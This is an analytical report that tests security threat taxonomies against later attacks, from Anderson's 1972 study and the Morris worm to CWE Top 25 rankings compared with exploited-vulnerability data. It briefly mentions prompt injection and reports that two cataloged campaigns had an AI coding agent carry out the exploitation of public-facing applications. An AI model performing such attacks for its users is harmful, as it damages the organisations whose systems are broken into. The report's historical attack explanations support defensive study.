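# How well security threat taxonomies have anticipated later attacks

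## What threat taxonomies are and how to test whether they anticipated attacks

A threat taxonomy sorts the weaknesses, attacks or risks of computer systems into named classes. Researchers have written them since the 1970s. Programmers use them to decide what to check in their code, and defenders use them to describe incidents in terms that other organisations will recognise. Security organisations have recently also published lists for language models and AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, keep memory and take actions over several steps.

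The word "taxonomy" has a strict sense and a loose one. Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, followed biology in requiring that a proper classification give each flaw exactly one place, as each animal belongs to one species. De Franco Rosa, Bonacin and Jino (2017), in *The Security Assessment Domain*, surveyed the literature and found authors using the word for glossaries, lists of concepts and hierarchies. Most of the lists that security teams use are taxonomies only in this looser sense.

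Bishop and Bailey also say that a taxonomy should help people detect flaws, remove related ones together, and recognise an attack in progress. It should leave a historical record that designers can use "to anticipate flaws in their systems". Because taxonomies and attacks both have dates, we can check whether taxonomies have served this last purpose.

### One flaw in four lists

A weakness is a type of mistake in design or code. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, defines it in *About CWE* as a condition that "could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a particular flaw in a particular product that an attacker can use. An exploit is the input or program that uses the flaw, and an attack technique is a kind of action that attackers take, such as breaking in through a public website. IEEE, the engineers' association,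 points out that a vulnerability causes harm only if an attacker is able to exploit it and has a path to reach it. A list of common weaknesses can therefore differ a good deal from a list of common attacks.

SQL injection is a convenient flaw to trace through the lists. Many websites keep their data in a database that takes commands written in SQL. A carelessly written program builds each command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. To look up a customer called Smith, it sends a command that ends in name = 'Smith'. If a visitor types a quotation mark and then some SQL, the quotation mark ends the name early and the database runs the rest as part of the command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as instructions. Lucideus' *An Introduction to CWE-89* (2018), a security company's blog post, credits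 the first description to Jeff Forristal, who wrote as "rain.forest.puppy" in 1998.

In May 2023 attackers were exploiting a flaw of this type in MOVEit Transfer, a program that companies use to exchange files. The flaw is listed as CVE-2023-34362 in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public register of disclosed vulnerabilities, which launched in 1999 according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* (2024). The US government's copy of the record, NIST's *CVE-2023-34362*, is dated 2 June 2023 and notes exploitation in May and June, so the attacks began before the record existed.

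The type of mistake behind the flaw is listed as CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's catalogue of weakness types. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a CWE number identifies a type of flaw, while a CVE number identifies one flaw in one product. CWE-89 entered the catalogue on 19 July 2006, long before the MOVEit attack, according to the history in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, part of a public vulnerability database.

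The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a Top 10 of web application risks every few years, which includes SQL injection in a broader category called Injection. That category ranked third in the 2021 edition, which was current when the MOVEit attacks began, and fifth in OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). The 2025 category covers 38 CWE types, ranging from cross-site scripting (planting a script in a page that other people load), which OWASP rates as frequent but low in impact, to SQL injection, which it rates as infrequent but high in impact.

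ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker techniques, describes the same event from the attacker's side. CIS, the Center for Internet Security, filed the MOVEit flaw under Exploit Public-Facing Application, a technique for getting into a network. MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018) covers any bug, glitch or misconfiguration in an internet-facing system, and it has no subdivisions. The technique's name doesn't mention SQL because the analyst starts from the attacker's point of entry, under the method in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Using MITRE ATT&CK® to Describe Vulnerabilities*. One of its examples is a flaw in Yokogawa industrial controllers that left credentials unsecured. That mistake has little in common with MOVEit's, but the technique is the same because the way in is again a web application.

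### Catalogues, rankings and records

People speak of all these publications as threat lists, although their makers promise rather different things.

CWE is a catalogue of weakness classes that aims to be complete. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, 16 of them new. MITRE claims that developers who know the weaknesses can remove them before a product ships, when doing so is cheaper. CWE doesn't indicate which of the 956 will matter next year, so as a forecast it can be wrong only by leaving something out.

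A ranking of classes is a bolder claim, because it tells readers where to look first. Examples are OWASP's Top 10 and the yearly CWE Top 25, which MITRE's *CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) presents as the "currently most common and impactful software weaknesses". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's announcement of the same list, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), goes further and calls the entries the most critical weaknesses that "adversaries exploit". But according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), the dataset behind the list was 39,080 CVE records, and a flaw gets a CVE record when it is disclosed, whether or not anyone ever attacks it.

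Rankings also differ for reasons unrelated to attackers. SQL injection came second in MITRE's 2025 Top 25 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed*, 2025), but OWASP ranked Injection fifth that year. MITRE ranks single weakness types using disclosed flaws, while OWASP ranks groups of types, mostly by the share of tested applications in which testers found at least one instance. MITRE forbids analysts from filing a vulnerability under an OWASP heading because it regards those headings as informal groupings, not weaknesses.

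Neither OWASP nor MITRE promises a forecast. OWASP wants its headings to raise "the baseline and awareness", and it describes its test data as "essentially looking into the past". It is still fair to judge the lists as predictions when they guide spending, because money spent this year protects against next year's attacks. MITRE recommends the Top 25 as a guide for investments and policies, and anyone who budgets from the top of a list downwards is using it as a forecast.

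A record of observed behaviour cannot warn of the first attack of its kind, but it can shorten the time until defenders elsewhere hear of that attack. CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) when it has evidence that attackers are using it. ATT&CK's technique pages consist largely of reported cases. The page for Exploit Public-Facing Application names several groups that used SQL injection, and it now includes two campaigns in which the attackers had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, do the exploiting. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes ATT&CK and similar frameworks as "organized around observed behavior and built retrospectively".

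### Four questions for each list

Four questions turn the comparison between a list and later attacks into something that can fail:

- Was the class in the list before the attacks came?
- Did it stand near the top?
- Was the entry specific enough to act on?
- How long was the lag between the first known use of the attack class and its appearance in the list?

The taxonomies did well on both presence and rank for the SQL injection flaw in MOVEit. CWE-89, the entry for SQL injection, had been in the catalogue for almost 17 years, and OWASP ranked Injection third.

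Whether an entry is specific enough depends on who has to act on it. CWE-89 is at the base level of MITRE's hierarchy, which runs from pillar through class and base down to variant. MITRE's *CWE-89* describes a base weakness as having enough detail "to provide specific methods for detection and prevention". A programmer can search the code for commands that include pasted text and rewrite them. The ATT&CK entry recommends updates, application firewalls, network segmentation and accounts with few privileges, which is sensible advice for the people who run MOVEit but of little use to the programmers who write it.

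Lag needs the most care of the four, though it looks the simplest. Eight years passed between Forristal's description in 1998 and the CWE entry in 2006, but MITRE only launched CWE in 2006, so the figure reflects the catalogue's age more than its editors' alertness. The same calculation gives twenty years for ATT&CK's technique, which was created in April 2018. The starting date is also uncertain, because 1998 is when the description was published and someone may have used the attack earlier. A fair comparison counts from the first attack or the launch of the list, whichever came later.

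Attacks can continue even when a taxonomy does well on all four questions. In May 2026 attackers exploited a SQL injection flaw in Drupal, a widely used system for running websites. The Hacker News (2026) reported that news of the exploitation came less than two days after the fix. SQL injection was by then a 28-year-old class of attack and was in every relevant list. A taxonomy can anticipate a class of attack, but it cannot show which product will fail next or make anyone write safer code.

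### What makes the test hard

A sufficiently broad class is never wrong, so a taxonomy should get very little credit when a later attack falls into one. The usual example is CWE-20, improper input validation. The cases in MITRE's *CWE-20* include SQL injection through an ID that should have been a number, a router that crashes on a malformed packet, a shop that credits customers who order a negative quantity, and a file-access flaw in a tool for managing language models. Someone who predicted in 1990 that programs would fail to check their input would have been right every year since, but the prediction would not have helped anyone decide where to look. MITRE now discourages analysts from using the class for real vulnerabilities and calls it "not useful for trend analysis", but they still use it. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's incident response centre that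 draws on several databases, showed 16,709 records under CWE-20 in July 2026.

Analysts usually classify an attack after it has happened, often using the taxonomy being tested. Coverage, the share of attacks that fit some class, then comes out high almost automatically, because the form asks for a CWE number and the analyst will find one to enter. Where classes are ambiguous, as Bishop and Bailey complained of the schemes of their day, the analyst can also choose the class that makes the taxonomy look better.

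A change in how weaknesses are sorted can change their ranking even when attackers' behavior stays the same. MITRE used to fold many specific weaknesses into a simplified set of 130 before it computed the Top 25, but it stopped in 2025. Improper privilege management (CWE-269) had 219 records that year and fell off the list. MITRE calculated that it would have had 633 with the more specific types folded in, which would probably have kept it on the list. The best protection against this problem is to use the class definitions as they stood before the attacks and have people with no stake in the result do the sorting.

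When a taxonomy ranks a threat highly and few attacks follow, the danger may have been exaggerated from the start, or attackers may have moved on because developers heeded the warning and fixed the mistake. Incident counts alone can't distinguish the two. The OWASP Top 10 is a mild example. OWASP reports that standardised login frameworks appear to be having "beneficial effects" on authentication failures, and it sees improvement in secure design since it added a design category in 2021. Both may be true, but OWASP compares neither trend with developers who carried on as before, and login frameworks might have spread without the Top 10.

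Some writers now claim a similar "defence effect" for prompt injection, text that makes a language model act against its developer's or user's intent. Such claims can be tested where some systems have the defence and others don't. If the warning worked, attackers should keep trying, and should still succeed against systems whose owners ignored it. If nobody attacks even the easy targets, the threat was more likely exaggerated, though attackers may also abandon a method once too few easy targets remain to make it worthwhile.

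Finally, the attack data are incomplete. KEV contains only exploitation that somebody noticed and reported. GCVE's *CVE-2026-9082* (2026) shows a KEV entry for the Drupal flaw dated 22 May 2026. Tenable's *CVE-2026-9082* (2026), a security vendor's page, added reports of exploitation attempts only on 27 May, and its summary still said that no exploitation "has been observed in the wild". A researcher who relied on Tenable during those five days would have counted the flaw as unexploited. The missing cases are probably not random, because ransomware gangs, unlike spies, announce themselves to their victims. Test data are incomplete too. OWASP warns that years can pass before testers can reliably find a new weakness at scale, so a class of weakness may be missing from the data because no tool looks for it yet.

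### The persistence forecast

Attack patterns change slowly, so a list can appear to predict attacks when it only repeats the previous year's. In an invented example, classes A to J were the ten most damaging kinds of attack last year, and this year K and L have replaced I and J. Copying last year's list, which is called the persistence forecast, gets eight of this year's ten right. A published list that gets eight right by repeating last year's ten therefore shows no foresight.

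The total can hide skill as well as exaggerate it. A rival list that drops G, H, I and J and adds K, L, M and N would also get eight right (A to F, K and L). It would include both newcomers, but it would also drop two classes that stayed dangerous and raise two false alarms. Newcomers caught and false alarms raised therefore need separate counts. Two newcomers a year are too few to distinguish insight from a lucky guess, so the test has to compare several editions.

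Real lists change about as little as the invented one. OWASP kept eight of its ten web headings from 2021 to 2025, renaming some slightly. Any foresight in the 2025 edition must be in the changes of rank or in the other two headings. One of these, mishandling of exceptional conditions, is new. OWASP describes the other, software supply chain failures, as an expansion of an older heading about outdated components.

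## Early classifications of software flaws, 1972 to 2005

The oldest flaw lists have half a century of later attacks to be judged against. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted computers that could hold secret and unclassified data side by side, with some users who had no security clearance at all. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that commercial operating systems gave limited protection against accidents and almost none against a user who attacked on purpose. An appendix describes seven classes of attack:

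- implied sharing, in which the operating system leaves passwords or other sensitive data in memory that a user can read
- scavenging, or searching memory and disks for what earlier users left behind
- incomplete parameter checking
- asynchronous interrupts, which break into a security check halfway through
- asynchronous attacks, which copy or change memory while the operating system is using it
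- Trojan horses, useful programs with a hidden function
- clandestine code changes, such as rigged updates

### Unchecked input and memory bounds in the 1970s

A program that asks the operating system for a service passes it parameters, many of which are memory addresses. Anderson describes a system that failed to check these addresses when it moved data between its own memory and the user's. A user could therefore overwrite part of the operating system with new instructions and take over the machine. Anderson considered this boundary between user programs and the operating system the main weakness of operating systems. With so many programmers at work, Anderson thought it nearly certain that "one or more important checks will be overlooked".

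Anderson describes an attack on a Honeywell computer whose operators had restricted ordinary users to BASIC and a cut-down version of FORTRAN. The operators had removed the features needed for one known method, writing data past the end of an array. The attackers instead filled an array with machine instructions and used a quirk of FORTRAN's GO TO statement to make the computer run them. They then collected other users' passwords from memory that the system had not cleared.

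The RISOS project (Research in Secured Operating Systems) at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory turned such observations into a formal taxonomy. *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin and colleagues, 1976) divided operating system flaws into seven categories: incomplete parameter validation, inconsistent parameter validation (routines that apply different rules to the same data), implicit sharing of confidential data, asynchronous validation (data that can change between the check and the use), inadequate identification or authorization, violable limits, and exploitable logic errors. Several of its examples repeat Anderson's almost word for word, so the agreement between the two lists is not independent confirmation.

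Abbott and colleagues classified buffer overflows under violable limits. They warned that programmers might not provide for a table or buffer reaching its maximum size, and that a user who exceeded that size might crash the system, slow it down, or destroy or expose data. They did not mention seizing control of the machine in that class, but gave examples of it in others, including parameter validation and, more often, asynchronous validation.

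The Protection Analysis project at the University of Southern California aimed to make the search for flaws routine. In *Pattern-Directed Protection Evaluation*, Carlstedt, Bisbey and Popek proposed searching operating systems with formal descriptions of error types. The project ended with four main groups: domain errors (failures to separate one program's resources from another's), validation errors, naming errors and serialization errors (operations in an unsafe order). In *Protection Errors in Operating Systems*, Carlstedt examined validation errors, in which a program relies on a condition it has not sufficiently checked, and conceded that the class was "a very broad one". Specialists knew of it by then. Carlstedt's 1978 annotated bibliography of the field lists incomplete parameter checking as a keyword for both Anderson's report and a 1972 workshop at Princeton.

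### The Morris worm

In *Protection Analysis* (1978), the project's final report, Bisbey and Hollingworth hoped to improve the systems used over the next ten years. Ten years later, in November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that disrupted thousands of Unix machines.

The Morris worm spread partly through fingerd, a program that answers network requests for information about a computer's users. Fingerd read each request into a 512-character space in memory without checking the request's length, and the worm sent 536 characters. The extra characters overwrote neighbouring memory, which is called a buffer overflow. They replaced the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the current routine ends. The new address pointed back into the request, where Morris had placed instructions for the processor to run.

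Abbott and colleagues had also described methods much like two others the worm used. The worm used a debugging command in the mail program sendmail, and they had recommended removing or strictly limiting the "hooks" that system programmers leave behind for debugging. It also guessed passwords, and they had warned against easily remembered ones such as a spouse's name. The 1970s lists therefore do well on presence, and also on lag, since Anderson had published the overwriting attack 16 years before the worm.

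*Buffer Overflows and History* (2008), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, blames secrecy for how few people acted on this early work, with Anderson's passage on overwriting memory as the main example. Abbott and colleagues did deliberately leave out many details to avoid increasing the number of people who could break into a system. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the Air Force cleared Anderson's report for public release, and the report includes a listing of the FORTRAN attack program.

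Accounts disagree about how widely buffer overflows were known before the Internet worm. In a 2006 mailing-list exchange, one participant concluded that they had not been well known even among security specialists. Blue Boar (2006), in *Re: 18th anniversary of Internet worm*, answered that some communities had known about and exploited them by 1972. At least a few Unix users knew about them too, since Toomey (2026), in *Buffer overflow found/fixed in v4 tape*, pointed to a story about one in a Unix newsletter from October 1978.

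The report's intended audience probably limited its influence more than secrecy did. Abbott and colleagues wrote for managers of government computer centres and analysed three mainframe-era operating systems, none of which was Unix. They noted that nearly all flaws in application software have direct analogies in operating systems, but the programmers of a small network service would have had to find a report about mainframes and work out the analogies themselves.

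Many designers also didn't expect malice. IBM built its OS/MVT system to withstand "accidental user errors" and made no explicit attempt to stop deliberate tampering, although a committee of its customers had complained in 1964 about the lack of work on security. According to the message that prompted Toomey's reply, nobody in the early days of Unix thought they had to protect against programs that did harm intentionally.

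Anderson also noted that scavenging could be prevented simply by erasing memory after use, but most users would not accept the slower machine. The choice of programming language similarly left some systems open to overflows. The FORTRAN system that Anderson's attackers faced checked array references while a program ran, at least in the main program. C, the usual language of Unix, has no such protection built in, as Wikipedia's *Buffer overflow* explains, so Unix programmers had to remember to add the checks themselves.

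Even the worm did not prompt a wide search for similar flaws. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Methods of Defense against Buffer Overflow Attacks*, programmers fixed the known cases, and overflow attacks stayed relatively rare until 1996. That year Elias Levy, writing as Aleph One, published instructions for building such attacks, and a surge of discoveries followed. *Buffer Overflows*, by Cowan, Wagle and colleagues, later called the flaw the "vulnerability of the decade", and memory errors still rank high in weakness lists. According to Shostack + Friends Blog, the open discussion that Levy started led to the protections that compilers and operating systems later acquired. Levy's detailed instructions thus led to many attacks and also to general defences, after 24 years in which a class name and a general description had led to little defensive work.

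### One flaw in several classes

Researchers in the 1990s had more flaws to work with and tried to sort them more carefully. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994), by Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, collected 50 documented flaws and classified each by how it arose, when it entered the system and where it was located. RISOS had combined these questions. Landwehr and his colleagues warned that their 50 cases were not a valid statistical sample, so the number of flaws in a class doesn't indicate how common that class will be.

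Taimur Aslam's 1995 scheme for Unix had three main groups: coding faults, operational faults (mostly bad configuration) and environment faults, which arise when sound components are combined in a setting they were not designed for. Aslam, Krsul and Spafford (1996) used the classes to organise a prototype database of vulnerabilities.

Krsul (1998), in *Software Vulnerability Analysis*, looked for the causes of software flaws in what programmers assume about the environment where their program will run, for example that an input will be short or that a file will not change. Krsul also observed that new software kept repeating the kinds of flaws that programming guides had listed since the 1970s. Bazaz and Arthur, in *On Vulnerabilities, Constraints and Assumptions*, considered Krsul's taxonomy one of the best to date but found that it left too much to interpretation. The taxonomy sorts assumptions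 by the object they concern and then by that object's attributes, but an environment variable (a setting that the operating system passes to a program) could count as either an object or an attribute of the running program.

Bishop and Bailey had made a more general version of this criticism in 1996. They showed that two flaws, one of them in fingerd, each fitted several classes under Protection Analysis, RISOS and Aslam's scheme, depending on the analyst's viewpoint and level of abstraction.

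Under RISOS, an analyst will classify the fingerd flaw as incomplete parameter validation if they start from the incoming request, because fingerd accepted a value outside the permissible range, or as violable limits if they start from the buffer, because the program let a user exceed a fixed size. The closest match at the level of individual memory locations is an example that Abbott and colleagues put under asynchronous validation and inadequate serialization. A user tricks a system routine into overwriting the stored instruction that controls where the routine returns.

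Aslam's scheme has the same difficulty. The missing length check in fingerd looks like a coding fault, but an analyst could reasonably call the takeover an environment fault, because the worm's request gave Morris control only on VAX computers. On the Sun machines of the day, it crashed fingerd.

The choice of class affects what a defender expects. In 1976, someone who filed overflows under RISOS's violable limits would have read about crashes and lost data, but not about a user taking over the machine, which was described under parameter validation. RISOS contained all the parts of the fingerd attack but spread them across classes, so it deserves only partial credit for anticipating the attack.

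Bishop's *Vulnerabilities Analysis* later proposed breaking each vulnerability into "primitive conditions" and classifying those. For fingerd, the conditions might be that input can run past the buffer, that it can reach the return address, and that the processor will run data as instructions. Removing any one of them stops the attack, even if nobody has yet found the flaw. Bazaz and Arthur similarly classified the constraints that a program can violate, each tied to a resource such as memory. Both approaches reduce the ambiguity, though analysts can still disagree about which condition matters most.

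By 2005 some researchers doubted that the old schemes were worth repairing. In *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, Weber, Karger and Paradkar called the available taxonomies "sadly out-of-date". But their keywords included argument validation, buffer overflows and asynchronous attacks, all of which Anderson would have recognised.

### VERDICT and wireless networks

If the same flaws keep returning, a list of old flaws should help predict those of a new system. Daniel Lough tried this in a 2001 Virginia Tech dissertation, *A Taxonomy of Computer Attacks with Applications to Wireless Networks*. Lough reduced three decades of earlier lists to four conditions: improper validation, improper exposure, improper randomness and improper deallocation (failing to clean up data or resources after use). Lough then applied this scheme, called VERDICT, to 802.11, the standard behind Wi-Fi, and reported many vulnerabilities.

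Later attacks on Wi-Fi fit the four conditions easily:

- In August 2001 Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir showed how to recover keys from WEP, the original Wi-Fi encryption, because of the way it combined a secret key with a changing public value. This fits improper randomness.
- In 2003 Bellardo and Savage demonstrated attacks that disconnected users with forged management messages, which network equipment accepted without checking the sender. This fits improper validation.
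- The KRACK attack of 2017 replayed a message from the connection procedure, so that a device reinstalled an old key and repeated values that it should have used only once. This fits improper validation or improper randomness.
- The Kr00k flaw, which the security company ESET published in 2020, affected chips that erased their key on disconnecting and then sent leftover data encrypted with a key of all zeros. This fits improper deallocation or improper exposure.

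VERDICT covers every attack considered here, but Lough presented its four conditions as sufficient for all computer attacks, and a scheme that broad can hardly be wrong. Coverage is therefore less useful to measure than whether the conditions would have led an engineer to the flaw. Improper randomness might well have, since it suggests a close look at how WEP generates its changing values. Improper validation would have been little help in finding the weakness behind KRACK, which survived for 13 years in a newer Wi-Fi standard. Researchers had even published a formal proof that the connection procedure was secure. VERDICT also gives no ranking, so an engineer would have had to check every part of the protocol for all four conditions.

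### IBM's predictions for web services

*A Vulnerability Taxonomy Methodology applied to Web Services* (Vanden Berghe and Riordan, 2005), IBM research report RZ 3630, was more ambitious. Web services let programs in different organisations call one another, usually by exchanging messages in XML, a text format for structured data. Few were in use in 2005, so there was little history of attacks on them. Vanden Berghe and Riordan assumed that the new systems would have variations of known vulnerabilities rather than fundamentally new ones. They thus repeated the persistence forecast, but also predicted where in the system each old flaw would reappear.

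They divided a web service into the client, the service itself, a directory that helps clients find services, and back-end systems such as databases. They also chose 17 properties, such as text-based messages or a managed environment like Java, and 54 past vulnerabilities from Bugtraq, a security mailing list and database. The score of a vulnerability *v* in a component *c* is a sum over all the properties *p*:

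score(*v*, *c*) = Σ influence(*p* on *v*) × presence(*p* in *c*)

Influence is +1 if the property makes the vulnerability more likely, −1 if less likely, and 0 otherwise. Presence is +1 if the component has the property, −1 if it has the opposite, and 0 if it has neither. A managed environment makes buffer overflows less likely, so its influence is −1. A service written in Java has this property, so its presence is +1 and the product adds −1 to the service's overflow score. A database written in C has the opposite property, so its presence is −1 and the product adds 1. The last step groups the scores into Bugtraq's seven broad classes.

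The scores are not probabilities, and every property carries equal weight. Vanden Berghe and Riordan acknowledged that experts might disagree about the influences. They suggested a good test but left it outside the scope of their paper. The test was to apply the method to an established technology without using knowledge of its past flaws, then compare the results with those flaws. Their conclusion that the web services results "validate our methodology" is therefore too strong, especially since they had said earlier that there wasn't enough public data to validate it.

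Twenty years of attacks now allow a rough check.

| Prediction in 2005 | Could it fail? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation errors in all components and across all connections | Hardly | Almost any attack by malicious message qualifies |
| XPath injection, the equivalent of SQL injection for queries on XML data | Yes | Much rarer than SQL injection, but in 2024 attackers took over GeoServer map servers that evaluated request text as XPath |
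| Attackers' input that makes XML software fetch outside files | Yes | In 2024 attackers used such a flaw to steal secret keys from thousands of Adobe Commerce shops |
| Few overflows in the services themselves, more in back-end systems written in C or C++ | Yes | Plausible: attackers who broke into Oracle's WebLogic server in 2017 had its Java code build harmful objects from XML, with no overflow |
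| Overflow attacks by a client on back-end systems more likely to succeed by way of the directory than by way of the web service | Yes | Little to test: IBM, Microsoft and SAP closed their public service directory in 2006 |

The two XML predictions are the most impressive because they identify a mechanism that a programmer could look for, but neither was quite new. Gregory Steuck had described the fetching of outside files in 2002, and Amit Klein had published on XPath injection in 2004. Vanden Berghe and Riordan still deserve credit for recognising that these attacks would matter.

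They did not name signature wrapping, which became one of the best-known attacks on XML services. An attacker leaves the signed part of a message intact and adds an unsigned part, so that one piece of software verifies the genuine request while another carries out the forged one. In 2011 researchers used it to take control of customer accounts through an Amazon cloud interface. Input validation is broad enough to include this attack but does not indicate how it works. RISOS's inconsistent parameter validation is much closer to the mechanism, although Abbott and colleagues had illustrated it in 1976 with file permissions, where one routine accepted a blank inside a permitted user's name and the others rejected it.

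The calculation itself contributed little to the successful XML predictions, because Bugtraq's seven classes are too coarse to separate XPath injection from any other bad input. Vanden Berghe and Riordan predicted XPath injection by analogy with SQL injection. XPath is used to query XML, as SQL is used to query databases, so careless programmers would probably make the same mistake with it.

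## The CWE catalogue and its Top 25 against exploited vulnerabilities

MITRE published the first public draft of CWE in March 2006, the year after Vanden Berghe and Riordan made their predictions for web services. Like them, MITRE started from past flaws. According to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* (2026), one important source was an earlier list that sorted more than 1,500 CVE records into about 290 types. MITRE then added material from other taxonomies and companies that make code-scanning tools. A catalogue built this way will probably cover mistakes that programmers repeat but miss most of those that nobody has reported yet.

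The full catalogue is too long to be a to-do list, so MITRE also publishes the Top 25. Experts chose the first list in 2009, but since 2019 MITRE has calculated the ranking from CVE records. The 2025 edition also gives the number of vulnerabilities in each class that are in KEV, the catalogue of exploited flaws, so we can compare the ranking directly with attacks.

### The Top 25 formula

Under MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), the score of a weakness class *w* is its frequency multiplied by its severity:

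score(*w*) = frequency(*w*) × severity(*w*) × 100

MITRE normalises both factors, which means rescaling them to run from 0 to 1:

frequency(*w*) = (records in *w* − fewest records) / (most records − fewest records)

severity(*w*) = (average CVSS in *w* − lowest CVSS) / (highest CVSS − lowest CVSS)

The records are the CVE records that analysts have assigned to the class. CVSS is a standard score from 0 to 10 for how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much harm would follow.

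Suppose the most common class has 8,000 records, the rarest has almost none, and CVSS scores run from 2 to 10. If the most common class has an average CVSS of 6, its frequency is 1, its severity is 0.5 and its score is 50. A class with 1,000 records and an average CVSS of 9 scores only about 11, and raising its average to 10 would bring the score only to 12.5.

The real list has the same bias. Mell, Bojanova and Galhardo (2024), in *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild*, say the Top 25 largely measures how many CVE records each class has. A few classes are so large that almost all the others are at the bottom of the frequency scale, where higher severity can do little to raise their scores.

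MITRE argues that if developers aren't making a mistake, it doesn't belong in the list, however bad its consequences. That is reasonable for a list that tells programmers which errors they are likely to make. It fits less well with CISA's claim that these are the weaknesses adversaries exploit, since even a CVSS score reflects only what an attacker could do with a flaw.

The formula also relies on past data. The 2025 list came out on 11 December 2025 and covers CVE records published between 1 June 2024 and 1 June 2025. MITRE had not announced a new edition by late November 2026, so the latest list was then based on records between 18 months and two and a half years old. A new kind of mistake can't rank until researchers have reported many examples and MITRE has created a class for them. OWASP has a similar problem with its test data and fills some places in its Top 10 from a survey of practitioners.

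### The 2025 ranking and exploited vulnerabilities

These are nine of the 25 classes in the list that CISA and MITRE released in December 2025:

| Weakness class | What goes wrong | Rank | KEV entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | An attacker can plant a script in a page that other people load | 1 | 7 |
| SQL injection | A visitor's text runs as a database command | 2 | 4 |
| Cross-site request forgery | A site accepts a request that an attacker tricked a logged-in user into sending | 3 | 0 |
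| Missing authorization | The program doesn't check whether a user is allowed to do something | 4 | 0 |
| Out-of-bounds write | The program writes outside the memory set aside for the data | 5 | 12 |
| Use after free | The program keeps using memory that it has already released | 7 | 14 |
| OS command injection | A visitor's text runs as a command to the operating system | 9 | 20 |
| Deserialization of untrusted data | The program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker controls | 15 | 11 |
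| Missing authentication for a critical function | The program doesn't check who the user is before an important action | 21 | 11 |

OS command injection had the most KEV entries but ranked ninth in the Top 25. Missing authentication ranked near the bottom but had as many KEV entries as the top four classes combined.

The Spearman coefficient measures how closely two rankings agree, and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Across all 25 classes, the coefficient between list position and number of KEV entries is 0.33, calculated for this report with a correction for ties. Two unrelated rankings of 25 items would produce a coefficient at least that far from zero about one time in ten, so the 2025 table is only weak evidence of a relation.

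The result depends heavily on cross-site request forgery and missing authorization. Without those two classes, the coefficient rises to 0.58. How to interpret the result therefore depends on whether attackers really neglect these classes or defenders fail to notice the attacks.

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) gives reasons to suspect that some exploitation goes undetected. In cross-site request forgery, the forged request looks valid to the site because it comes from a real user's browser, and the attacker's link reaches the user outside the network that the site's defenders monitor. Attacks on weak authorization are also hard to detect unless the monitoring tool knows what each user of the application should be allowed to do.

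VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited vulnerabilities, checked the 2024 list against its own, broader record of exploitation. Cross-site request forgery ranked fourth that year, but VulnCheck found only one exploited case among the flaws disclosed in the period, in a plugin for the website software WordPress. Among those flaws it found no exploited null pointer dereferences, in which a program tries to use a memory address that points nowhere and usually crashes, and the most recent exploited one it knew of was from 2019. These findings make it less likely that KEV has missed many attacks, although VulnCheck may have missed some of the same ones.

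VulnCheck also found that 37% of the cross-site scripting records came from organisations that register flaws in the WordPress ecosystem. Cross-site scripting may therefore rank first in large part because researchers search WordPress plugins so thoroughly.

Counts of exploited flaws depend on how similar cases are grouped. Six of VulnCheck's exploited cases of hard-coded passwords were in video recorders from one manufacturer, Hitron, and had identical descriptions. Counting them as one flaw would give that class a much lower exploitation rate. The counts in the 2025 table are also small enough that one busy group of attackers or one badly made product can move a class several places.

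The 25 classes had 123 KEV entries between them. In January 2026 MITRE counted 182 exploited vulnerabilities from the same period, fewer than one in 200 of the flaws disclosed. At least about a third of the exploited vulnerabilities belonged to no class in the Top 25. Some of these were described too vaguely to be classified properly.

MITRE applied the Top 25 formula to the 182 exploited vulnerabilities alone and got a very different order. OS command injection came first, followed by use after free, out-of-bounds write and missing authentication. Cross-site scripting fell to tenth, and SQL injection dropped out of the top ten. MITRE suggests that attackers may prefer flaws that are easy to exploit or let them run their own code, and that scanning tools easily find certain other flaws, which increases the number of records for those flaws.

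Authentication bypass using an alternate path, where a program has a proper login but leaves another way in, ranked eighth but isn't in the Top 25. In the previous year's data, VulnCheck found only 33 records of it, but attackers had exploited five of them, about one in seven. A class like this scores low in the Top 25 formula because programmers seldom make the mistake, even though attackers often exploit it when they do.

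### Last year's exploited classes as a forecast

We can also test how well the 2024 Top 25 predicted which weaknesses attackers would exploit next. Its first ten classes included five of the ten in MITRE's 2025 ranking of exploited weaknesses. A persistence forecast, which assumes that the previous year's exploited weaknesses will recur, does better. Seven of the ten classes in MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2025) appeared again in the 2025 ranking.

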